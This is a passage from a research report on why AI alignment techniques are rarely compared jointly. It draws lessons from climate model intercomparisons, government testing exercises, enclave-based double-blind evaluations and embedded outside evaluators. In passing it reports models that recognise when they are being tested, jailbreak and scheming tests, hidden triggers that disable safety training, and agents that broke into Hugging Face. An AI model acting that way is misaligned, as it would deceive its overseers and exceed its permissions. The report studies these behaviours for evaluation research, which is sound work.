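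Defenders of CMIP reply that most of it is optional and that groups would run many of the compulsory experiments anyway. The poll of modelling centres, taken nearly twenty years after CMIP began, gives them some support. Only 8 of the 26 possible tuning targets it covered were very important or decisive to at least 35 per cent of centres, so centres that ran the same experiments were still pursuing different goals.

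An alignment protocol with a headline score would tell groups which quantities to get right, which CMIP doesn't do. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if climate modellers agreed on one combination of metrics, their results would converge without anyone knowing more about the climate. The spread between results would then no longer reflect the remaining uncertainty.

Safety benchmarks can reward the wrong work. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with a measure of general capability and found that about half of the benchmarks largely tracked it. Scores for truthfulness and resistance to fixed attacks rose with capability. Scores for bias, calibration and resistance to adaptive attacks were much less closely related to capability, and more capable models tended to do worse on measures of sycophancy and of the risk of helping to build weapons. A company could therefore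 present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

Later work suggests a less uniform picture. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that strictness in refusing harmful requests was almost unrelated to truthfulness, so general capability can't be driving both. The gains that Chen and colleagues measured probably don't just reflect greater capability either, since they came with worse instruction-following. Comparing techniques is also less prone to this confusion than comparing companies' models, because every group starts from the same model. Organisers should still measure general ability before and after applying each technique, in case it raises truthfulness only by making the model more knowledgeable.

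### Which remedies would work?

Held-out tests, which participants never see, are the usual defence against tuning. They are necessary, but Chatbot Arena is an example of how they can fail. Nobody could see the next month's prompts, but 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January, and companies could still submit many entries and pick the luckiest. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to, say, three private versions at a time. An alignment project would need similar rules even if it kept the test sealed with cryptography. Neither sealed tests nor these rules help with evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test it has never seen.

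Rotating the tasks makes tuning to them less useful and lets organisers cover failures that nobody had thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the existing tests had missed. The company suspended access and wrote new tests based on those failures.

However, rotating the tasks can distort comparisons between old and new entries. Singh and colleagues simulated 2,000 contests among four models as the tasks gradually changed from one kind to another. Model B had a 90 per cent chance of beating model D on the first kind and a 20 per cent chance on the second. When D dropped out halfway, its early defeats still counted but it had no chance to make up for them, and the final ranking of all four models changed. To avoid this, organisers would have to rerun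 the leading older techniques on each new set of tasks, which takes little compute on small models.

A small compulsory core with optional extensions is the best protection against narrowing, because it limits what each group must do. It does not prevent tuning, and may concentrate it on the core, which every group has to run. CMIP reduces the temptation to tune by including experiments with no observed answer, such as quadrupling carbon dioxide, although Mauritsen and Roeckner's work shows that modellers can still aim for a particular climate sensitivity. An alignment project could use its core to check that each technique works as described, and use hidden tasks to find out which works best.

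Adversarial audits are harder to prepare for than fixed tests, because an auditor can change tactics in response to what the model does. That freedom also makes two audits difficult to compare, so audits are more useful for checking fixed tests than for replacing them. The organisers could give one auditor equal time with models trained by each of the leading techniques, without revealing which technique was used for which model. If the auditor ranked the models differently from the fixed tests, readers would have reason to doubt the tests.

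Auditors can also examine the tests themselves. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research organisation Transluce, describes a six-week arrangement agreed in November 2026. Transluce staff will work at OpenAI and assess how well the company's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. A joint project could commission the same kind of review before each round.

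But evaluation awareness also occurs in audits, which is where Anthropic's figure of 43 per cent came from. The most direct check is to compare tests with ordinary use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but the organisers would need records that only the companies hold.

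## Why alignment groups rarely run joint comparisons

George Boer of the Canadian Centre for Climate Modelling and Analysis recalled at a 2009 symposium that climate modellers were often "fiercely protective" of their results in the early days. *Celebrating Two Decades of the Program for Climate Model Diagnosis and Intercomparison*, by Potter, Bader and colleagues, reports the talk and adds that many people then saw no need for more than one climate model. Yet by the mid-1990s about 30 groups were running the same experiment and sharing the output. They had financial and organisational help that alignment researchers mostly lack.

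### What brought the climate groups in

In 1989 the climate scientist W. Lawrence Gates presented the US Department of Energy with a plan for comparing climate models. The department agreed to pay for a permanent office, PCMDI, at Lawrence Livermore, partly because the laboratory already had the computers and a group of atmospheric scientists. According to PCMDI, the department is still its main funder.

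The office could offer groups computer time. Durack and colleagues report that this drew 12 modelling groups from around the world into the first atmospheric project, and according to PCMDI's documentation, many groups would otherwise have lacked the resources. Many of the groups belonged to publicly funded centres that ran climate models anyway. The World Climate Research Programme, an international body, provided the scientific direction, so a group in Europe or Japan was not simply sending its results to an American laboratory.

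The first experiments were also simple. FANGIO, the project on clouds, raised and lowered the sea temperature by 2 degrees, which needed far less computing than a full simulation of climate change. In return for taking part, groups could compare their model with everyone else's and have outside researchers analyse the results. For the IPCC's fourth report, PCMDI distributed 31 terabytes of output to more than 1,200 scientists, who wrote over 300 articles. PCMDI says it led climate researchers to expect access to each other's simulations.

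The IPCC's reports give the work a deadline. CLIVAR's meeting in January 2027, for example, is meant to produce papers before the next report's cut-off on 15 March. In 2013, before anyone knew whether there would be a sixth report, the planners of CMIP's sixth phase drew up a schedule so that groups would not face a last-minute rush.

Neither the deadlines nor the money is guaranteed. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that countries have again put off deciding when the next IPCC reports will appear. Four American groups usually take part in CMIP, but E&E News' *Trump cuts threaten US role in global climate modeling* describes their role in the seventh phase as unclear after staff cuts. One person quoted there calls the work "way more effort than anyone could do in their spare time." But the European Space Agency now also supports CMIP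 by hosting its project office, according to ESA's *What is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project?*

At the end of 2026, alignment researchers have simple first experiments, such as finding a circuit or a planted flaw, and data and models that anyone can download. They have no organization like PCMDI with permanent staff to run comparisons of techniques and computer time to give away. Governments fund AI safety institutes, which have an international network, but the network tests AI models, not alignment techniques. No regular assessment depends on every group having run the same experiments.

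### Five explanations

There are at least five plausible reasons, besides secrecy, why alignment groups rarely run joint comparisons. They could all be true, but they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we should see if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Researchers get credit for new methods | Entrants bring their own inventions, and only people with other incentives rerun existing methods |
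| Adapting a method to someone else's setup is costly | Groups enter only the cheapest parts, and more join when the organisers do the work |
| AI models change faster than groups can agree on a protocol | Comparisons are rare on new models but common on old ones |
| No body owns the task | Comparisons happen where an institution takes charge, and stop when it leaves |
| Researchers disagree about the goal | Groups readily join a comparison with a narrow, agreed target |

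### The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task

In 2025 the organisers of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work internally, ran a shared task, an open contest in which everyone works on the same problem with the same data. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules and results. The contest used the tasks, metrics and four AI models of MIB, the interpretability benchmark discussed earlier. The models range from GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

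Entrants looked for circuits in the first track and causal variables in the second. They developed their methods on public data and uploaded the results, which the organisers scored on a hidden test set. In the Mary-and-John task, the hidden set contained names and objects absent from the public data.

Three teams entered eight methods in the contest's circuit track, and a fourth team entered two in the causal-variable track. Eight of the fourth team's nine members also worked on one of the circuit entries, so the contest attracted only about three separate research groups. Another of the circuit teams included two of the contest's eight organisers.

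The entry by Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods. The simplest version averaged the scores that three kinds of attribution patching gave to each connection in the network. Another used scores from a fast method as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections to remove. A hybrid averaged the results of all four. These are the scores on CPR, the metric that rewards circuits for performing the task well:

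| Method | Mary-and-John task, GPT-2 | Mary-and-John task, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three kinds of attribution patching | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Average of the three | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
| Fast method, then edge pruning | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 |

The hybrid beat the best kind of attribution patching by 31, 15 and 3 per cent. But combining methods doesn't always help. On multiple choice, the plain average did much worse than the best method it included. On GPT-2, the exact method, which overwrites one connection at a time, had already scored 2.30, so the hybrid's lead there was smaller than it appears in the table.

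Nikankin and colleagues focused on how to choose connections after scoring them. Some connections appeared to help on some examples and hurt on others, so the team recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data and discarded connections whose effect kept changing sign. They also reserved a share of each circuit for helpful connections and used an optimisation program to pick the best set, whereas earlier methods added connections one by one.

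Their circuits did especially well on CMD, the distance from the full model's behaviour (0 is best). They scored 0.01 on the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5, but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, where one of the simplest methods scored 0.09. The third team, Brunello and colleagues, traced whole paths from input to output. This worked well on GPT-2 (0.02) but poorly on Qwen-2.5 (0.57, where random circuits score 0.72). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly won, because the best method depends on the metric.

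In the other track, Hirlimann and colleagues extended distributed alignment search (DAS), the leading method, to combine a model's internal numbers in non-linear ways. The score on Llama rose from 58 to 70 per cent when the variable was the country a city belongs to, but there was no gain when the variable was the carried 1 in addition. Arad and colleagues caution that such flexible methods can find a variable that the AI model does not use, so the higher scores need further checks.

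Two of the five explanations don't fit this contest. Disagreement about the goal can't explain the low turnout, because the contest had a narrow target and agreed metrics. The pace of change can't explain it either, because GPT-2 dates from 2019 and no one is likely to update it.

The computing required is a better explanation for why joint comparisons are rare. On CPR, two of the three circuit teams have results only for the two smallest AI models, which cover 3 of the 11 combinations of model and task. Arad and colleagues think the gaps may reflect limited memory, long running times or a shortage of GPUs before the deadline, but they don't know which, and they did not measure how much computing each method needs. PCMDI solved this sort of problem for the climate groups by giving them computer time.

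The entries also fit the explanation based on credit. All ten were new methods or new combinations, which the teams described in their own papers. Nobody entered simply to check someone else's method. But this is weak evidence, because the organisers had already supplied results for the existing methods.

The turnout may not be as bad as it looks. The first round of AIMIP attracted only six groups, even though climate modellers had been running such projects for more than 30 years. MIB was also new in 2025, so teams had little time to prepare.

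### Joint tests by government institutes

The international network of government AI institutes has run three joint exercises, all on AI models. Its staff are tasked with improving testing and presumably have less need than academics to publish new methods.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes the first joint exercise. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one open model, Llama 3.1 405B. They chose easy public tests because their aim was to learn about the testing process. Their technical staff met every week.

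On a test of primary-school mathematics, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each question. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight, but the Americans measured a score of 96.4 per cent and the Singaporeans 89.9. The teams shared their code and logs, and traced the differences to how their software extracted answers from the model's replies and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent, and the British score was 94.8.

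In the second test, the model answered questions about short passages, and some of the questions had no answer. This time the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British institute scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States 82.7. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its prompt. There was no bug to fix, so the teams discussed reporting a range of scores across different prompts. They also suggested that testers register their plans in advance.

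The United States does not appear among the participants in the other two exercises, which involved Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on the second, which tested the safeguards of two open models in ten languages. Singapore ran all the tests, and Japan and Australia repeated them in Japanese and Mandarin with slightly different computing setups. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and judged the answers.

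Human judges compared their judgements with an AI judge's. The two differed on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. The human judges also sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The Canadian team assessed answers in Cantonese under Canadian law. The copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems had expired in Canada, so a prompt meant to tempt the model into infringing it could not test whether the model would do so.

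The third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents in two strands. In one, Singapore again ran the main tests, on fraud and leaks of private information in nine languages. One AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and a second on 23 to 41 per cent. Both disagreed with humans more than the AI judge in the earlier exercise had, though the comparison is rough because the exercises used different tasks and models.

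The cybersecurity strand is a better pattern for sharing the work. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office first ran the same 119 hacking puzzles on two open models to make sure their setups matched. Each then varied different settings while holding the rest constant. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. A higher temperature lowered success for one of the two models, although the results section and the summary differ on which one.

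Reading the transcripts also exposed faults in the tests. One puzzle told agents to open a file called encrypt.txt when the file was named encrypt.py, and this mistake alone caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail.

These exercises support the explanation that joint comparisons are rare because no institution is in charge of them. Once one was, nine participants were willing to work together twice. The exercises also support the explanation that joint comparisons take a lot of resources, because for most of the work one institute ran the tests and the others contributed what they could do easily or uniquely well, such as judging answers in their own language. This made it easy to join but gave fewer chances to compare testers.

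The network could in principle cover alignment techniques too. It has a new name, and the United Kingdom now coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. But its next priority is guidance on testing agents, and resources are limited. AISI notes that the French institute has published advice for evaluators short of time and computing power. The institute recommends first working out which decision a test will inform, and starting with light tests to see whether anything is worth examining further.

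### Earlier contests to find hidden flaws

Security researchers ran contests to find planted flaws years before AuditBench. In TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, teams built detectors for trojans, hidden triggers that make a neural network misbehave. The US standards institute, NIST, ran the detectors over many rounds on sealed collections of networks, only some of which contained trojans. TrojAI is probably the closest any neighbouring field has come to the climate intercomparison projects, with a government paying the teams and a separate institution testing the detectors.

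The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, let anyone work on similar problems. It used image classifiers in 2022 and included language models in 2023. In 2024, Rando and colleagues held a contest at a security conference to find secret strings of text that switched off a language model's safety training.

These contests show that groups will compare detection methods on hidden answers when someone offers money, prizes or a place to publish. But the entrants knew what kind of flaw to look for. An auditor who is told only that something may be wrong with a model has a harder job, and different techniques may work best for it.

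### Which explanations hold up

Secrecy can't fully explain why joint comparisons are rare. Anyone could download the AI models and public data for the BlackboxNLP task, and academic groups that publish everything they do were free to enter, but hardly any did. Secrecy may still explain why companies don't compare training methods on their best models.

The pace of change looks like the weakest of the five explanations. The first government exercise took about two months, well within the useful life of most models, and interpretability researchers still study GPT-2. Pace matters more for comparisons that have to use the latest proprietary models. Disagreement about the goal can explain why nobody has tried to compare techniques across the whole field, but not why so few groups join comparisons on a single, well-defined task.

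The effect of ownership is harder to assess, because every joint comparison that takes place has an organiser. Having an organiser is not enough, since the BlackboxNLP contest had eight and still attracted few teams. PCMDI and TrojAI also had money to spend on the participants.

That leaves a lack of credit and a lack of resources, which are difficult to separate because a researcher who expects little credit will also be less willing to spend a month adapting code. The organisers of a future contest could separate them by offering some interested teams computer time and an engineer's help, and others guaranteed co-authorship of the main paper. If the first offer brought in many more teams, lack of resources would be the main obstacle.

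### Could AI agents run everyone's methods?

If the main obstacle is the labour of adapting methods, AI agents might remove it. One team could give its agents the published code for twenty techniques and have them run every technique on the same models, with no work from the techniques' inventors. Anthropic's study of automated researchers, described earlier, suggests that this amount of work is feasible. Agents could also put equal effort into tuning each method.

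Computing would still cost money, and for large models it might cost more than the labour. Agents may also use unfamiliar techniques badly or, like the one in AuditBench, often leave a tool unused. An agent will probably do best with popular methods that have clear instructions and many published examples, so an obscure technique could score low because it is poorly documented.

A single team would also lose a way of catching its own mistakes. If Singapore's institute had tested Llama by itself in 2024, it might well have published 89.9 per cent, since the figure isn't obviously wrong. Its staff looked for a fault because two other teams had reported higher scores. Agents working from one set of instructions could make the same error in testing all twenty techniques, and their results would still look consistent.

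Authors also contribute judgement about which settings matter and when a result looks wrong, and they are more likely to accept a poor score if they helped produce it. Durack and colleagues describe how CMIP's organisers ask the modelling groups before each phase whether they want another one, on the understanding that the project would end if the groups didn't think it worth the effort. A comparison that needs nobody's cooperation would not have that check, and its organisers could spend years measuring something few researchers cared about.

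As a compromise, agents could adapt each technique, and its authors could receive the code and settings before anyone has seen a score. They would have perhaps two weeks to correct mistakes, which is far less work than entering a contest. A second team, using agents built on a different AI model, could then rerun a sample to look for errors that the first team's agents made throughout.

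## Does commercial secrecy rule a joint comparison out?

Secrecy did not keep anyone out of the BlackboxNLP contest, because anybody could download its AI models. The developers of the strongest models, however, keep the weights, the activations and most of the training data private, so a comparison that includes these models can use only what the companies will reveal. Depending on its design, a comparison may need anything from a few scores to a copy of the model.

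### What a company would have to reveal

| What the company reveals | Comparisons that need it | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Published training techniques, which each company tries on its own model | Bad publicity, and clues about an unreleased model's abilities |
| A description of its own technique | The company's technique in other groups' hands, on shared models | Rivals may copy it |
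| Training data | An exact repeat of the company's training, or a search for leaked test questions | Rivals may copy expensive data, and people whose work is in it may sue |
| Activations | Interpretability methods, and auditing tools that read a model's internals | Clues to the model's design, and material for training an imitation |
| Weights | Techniques that outsiders use to retrain the model on their own computers | Permanent loss of control over the product |

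Scores are enough to compare training techniques if the techniques are public. Each company would apply them to its own model, run the agreed tests before and after, and report the change. Anthropic has already published results of this kind in its work on automated researchers. Readers could compare training data chosen by an AI with Anthropic's full alignment training without learning what that training consists of. A secret technique can therefore serve as a reference point, although outsiders have to trust that the company tried equally hard with both techniques.

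A company gives up more when it describes its own technique in enough detail for others to run it. Some of the methods that make a model follow instructions safely also make it useful, so a rival might use the description to build a better product. But companies publish many alignment methods anyway, and for those the organisers would mainly need working code.

Few comparisons need a company's training data, since the organisers can give every group the same dataset. The main exception is checking whether test questions leaked into that data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

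Even a small sample of activations reveals something about a model's design, because the length of each list of numbers is the width of the network at that point. A large sample reveals much more, and a rival could train its own model to reproduce the activations. Llama 3.3 70B, the open model behind AuditBench, produces 8,192 numbers per layer for every token. At two bytes per number, one layer's activations for a million tokens take up about 16 gigabytes.

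Model weights are the hardest thing to ask companies for. A company that loses control of its weights loses the product, and anyone with a copy can train away the model's safeguards. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a test secret. Companies sometimes release less valuable models, and NVIDIA and Google Research both joined AIMIP, whose organisers expected participants to release models.

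### The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results at the same time in late August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It tested the Claude models through Anthropic's public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests, but OpenAI's testers otherwise had roughly the same access as a paying customer.

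| OpenAI's test | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | Users try to trick the model into revealing it | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores |
| Jailbreaks | 60 forbidden requests, each in about 20 disguised versions | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Factual questions without web search | The model can answer or decline | The Claude models declined up to 70 per cent of the time; o3 declined much less and made more errors |
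| Scheming | 13 scenarios, 100 runs of each | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; the two companies' models hardly differed overall |

Anthropic's tests covered cooperation with misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with harmful requests and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

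OpenAI warned readers, with good reason, not to treat its results as a like-for-like comparison. After reading many of the jailbreak answers, its staff concluded that most of the gap between the Claude models and o3 and o4-mini came from the automatic grader. The grader scored blunt refusals correctly but often marked more tactful ones as failures, and it made this error more often with Claude.

Many of the tests also came from OpenAI's work on its own models. In one, users try to talk a model out of its original instructions. Human testers had found the prompts by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI then gave Claude the same prompts. Both Claude models did better than o3. They may be better at keeping to instructions, or the prompts may exploit weaknesses specific to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had also developed most of the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models,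 so the near tie between the two companies' models on those scenarios is hard to interpret.

Differences between the products also complicated the comparison. In another test, the model had to act as a maths tutor without giving away the answer. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions, called a developer message, which the Claude models lacked. With it, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. OpenAI left these figures out of the main comparison so that all the models would get their instructions the same way. That is fair to Claude, but a business choosing a model would want to know the higher figures too.

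The ranking of models on factual questions depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers on one of its tests, although o3 answered far more often. Suppose a cautious model answers 30 questions out of 100, a bold one answers 90, and each gets half of its answers right. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer costs half a point, the bold model wins 22.5 to 7.5. If a wrong answer costs two points, the cautious model wins with −15 against −45. Two companies that each chose a sensible penalty could therefore report opposite rankings.

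The exercise was a cross-evaluation rather than an intercomparison because each company brought its own tests. Even if the companies had run both sets of tests on all six models, they would have compared only finished products. Opus 4 and o3 differ in their original training, their data and probably their size, so a gap between their results can't be credited to an alignment technique. To compare techniques, each company could have applied the same two published methods to one of its own models and reported only the changes in scores. Secrecy therefore didn't prevent an intercomparison. OpenAI concluded that more standardised testing software would make the next round easier.

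Anthropic and OpenAI were in a commercial dispute at the same time. Wired reported at the start of August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, which forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety tests. This exception allowed testing to continue, but it also shows how much a comparison through an API depends on the goodwill of the company that provides the API.

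In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to agreeing to a second exercise, apparently before that year's cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. The programme OpenAI announced in November brought in outside organisations instead of a competitor.

### How a double-blind evaluation works

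A tester who uses a company's API has to send the company the test questions, and the company could later train on them, even by accident. If the company gives the tester the model instead, the weights could leak. In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a pilot meant to avoid both problems (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*).

The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer that keeps its contents secret even from the company that owns the machine. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into it. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in memory, so someone who inspected the memory would see only scrambled data. The chip can also produce a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. If anyone has altered the software, the fingerprint will not match. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure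 with seven steps:

1. The company gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it. The evaluator gathers the test questions and the code that scores the answers.
2. One side rents an enclave and starts it. That side can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side asks the enclave for its signed fingerprint.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a mock version of its model or test for the other to practise on.
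5. Both sides upload their real files. Either can black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets.
6. Each side reviews the other's code. For the blacked-out parts, a program checks that they use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. Both sides then approve the run.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to one or both sides, as they have agreed.

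Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. AVERI, a research institute for AI verification, used questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark made by the industry consortium MLCommons. The questions dealt with subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no AI model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the model on harmful content specific to Singapore. PySyft, software made by the non-profit OpenMined, coordinated the exchange between the testers and Google DeepMind. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither tester could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

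A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's institute used GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset, so it protected nothing secret. The new pilot is therefore an advance. But Trask and colleagues give no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure, not about Gemini's safety.

The pilot also fell short of the full design in two ways. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer do not collude. Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and ran the service that signed and verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust the company it was testing more than the design intends. Google also found it too difficult to rewrite all of Gemini's code with open-source functions, which left some code that AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict to the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it, but organisations on less friendly terms might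 not have.

The seven steps also don't prove that the weights in the enclave are the ones customers use. The testers could check by asking both versions some harmless questions and comparing the answers, much as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues identified models from their answers. Like any other sealed test, the enclave does nothing about evaluation awareness.

### Could interpretability groups use an enclave?

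Interpretability methods need activations, which the model produces inside the enclave. An interpretability group could upload code that reads them there and receive only a diagnosis, without seeing the weights or revealing its method to the company. Trask and colleagues mention probing activations and steering a model among the tests that need direct access to its weights, but the pilot used only questions and answers.

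The approved list should suit this work quite well, since most interpretability code uses the same basic operations on lists of numbers as the model itself. A short diagnosis could also leak only a tiny part of a model. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, so copying them out would take 100 million diagnoses of 2 kilobytes. A diagnosis could still reveal a smaller secret, such as an unusual feature of the model's design, so the company would want to restrict its format as well as its length.

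Exploratory research would be much harder. A researcher who notices something odd in one layer wants to examine it in several other ways, and any new code for this would need another review. Finding the right layer is difficult without knowing how the network is built, though a mock model with the same layout might help. Training sparse autoencoders takes huge numbers of activations and a lot of computing power, and the pilot had only one graphics processor. Trask and colleagues say that larger models will need clusters of enclaves, which they have not tried yet.

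Auditing agents raise a different problem, because the investigator may run on another company's computers. In AuditBench the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which runs on computers chosen by Anthropic. If it investigated a Google model in an enclave, the messages between them would have to leave the enclave, and Anthropic could read them. The organisers would need an investigator with open weights that could run inside the enclave. An enclave is therefore better suited to a finished method that reports in a fixed format, such as a lie detector that gives each conversation a score. Such methods are also the easiest to compare under a common protocol.

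Trask and colleagues cite an NVIDIA estimate that encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing. They found that staff time for legal agreements and code review was a larger burden. NVIDIA makes the chips, and several members of the team work for Google or OpenMined, but none of them has an obvious reason to exaggerate the staff time.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A company can also bring outsiders to the model. OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that staff from four organisations would study its models and safeguards from the inside. One of the four is METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour.

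| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | Training runs, using interpretability methods | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some of them for publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
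| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

The argument for such access is that much of what matters happens before a model is finished. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research points to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that the problem arose too early in development for a test of the final model to have caught it. Access during training would also help a comparison of training techniques, because evaluators could see when a technique begins to work and whether later training undoes it.

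Publication terms determine how much others learn from an outside assessment. In June 2026 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and could read its raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning it writes before answering (METR, 2026). METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. In September OpenAI issued principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that these include time to fix problems before publication.

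The November terms give the assessors more freedom. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the full report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will say publicly which requests for access OpenAI refused.

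*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which let OpenAI request the removal of confidential evidence but not of a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of Apollo's work essential. That right matters for a comparison too, because readers can make some allowance for a gap in the results if an assessor has explained it.

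Anthropic had pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but says its programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Anthropic announced its partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September.

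More access alone would not make the results comparable. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results of such access useful. At OpenAI, the four organisations will study different subjects with different methods, so their reports will not show whose methods are better.

OpenAI could run a comparison under the same arrangement with little extra work. It could plant flaws in several copies of an unreleased model, mix them with clean copies and give the set to all four organisations. They would report which copies they thought were flawed, what the flaws were and how long the search took. OpenAI would have little reason to withhold the success rates, since the flaws would be artificial. It would have to change its ban on publishing results about internal models, or use a model it had already released.

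METR has come closest to a common procedure for private models. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then, once the companies had approved what it could disclose, a public report covering all four. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically. The exercise assessed the risks at each company, not alignment techniques, but it shows that rival companies will let one outside body examine their best models for a single project. Each company controls what METR can disclose about it, which weakens the public report. The organisers of a comparison could reduce this problem by agreeing before the first test which figures they will publish.

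### Competition law

Even companies willing to share information may worry that US antitrust law, which bars competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, forbids it. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

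The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement to slow down, which is very different from an agreement to run the same tests. Customers lose nothing when two companies measure deception in the same way. The legal risk would grow if the companies used the project to exchange plans for unreleased products, or agreed not to sell models that scored below some threshold. Such a threshold might make customers safer, but competitors would be deciding together what to keep off the market. Enclaves don't reduce this risk, because they protect files and don't limit what the companies can agree to do.

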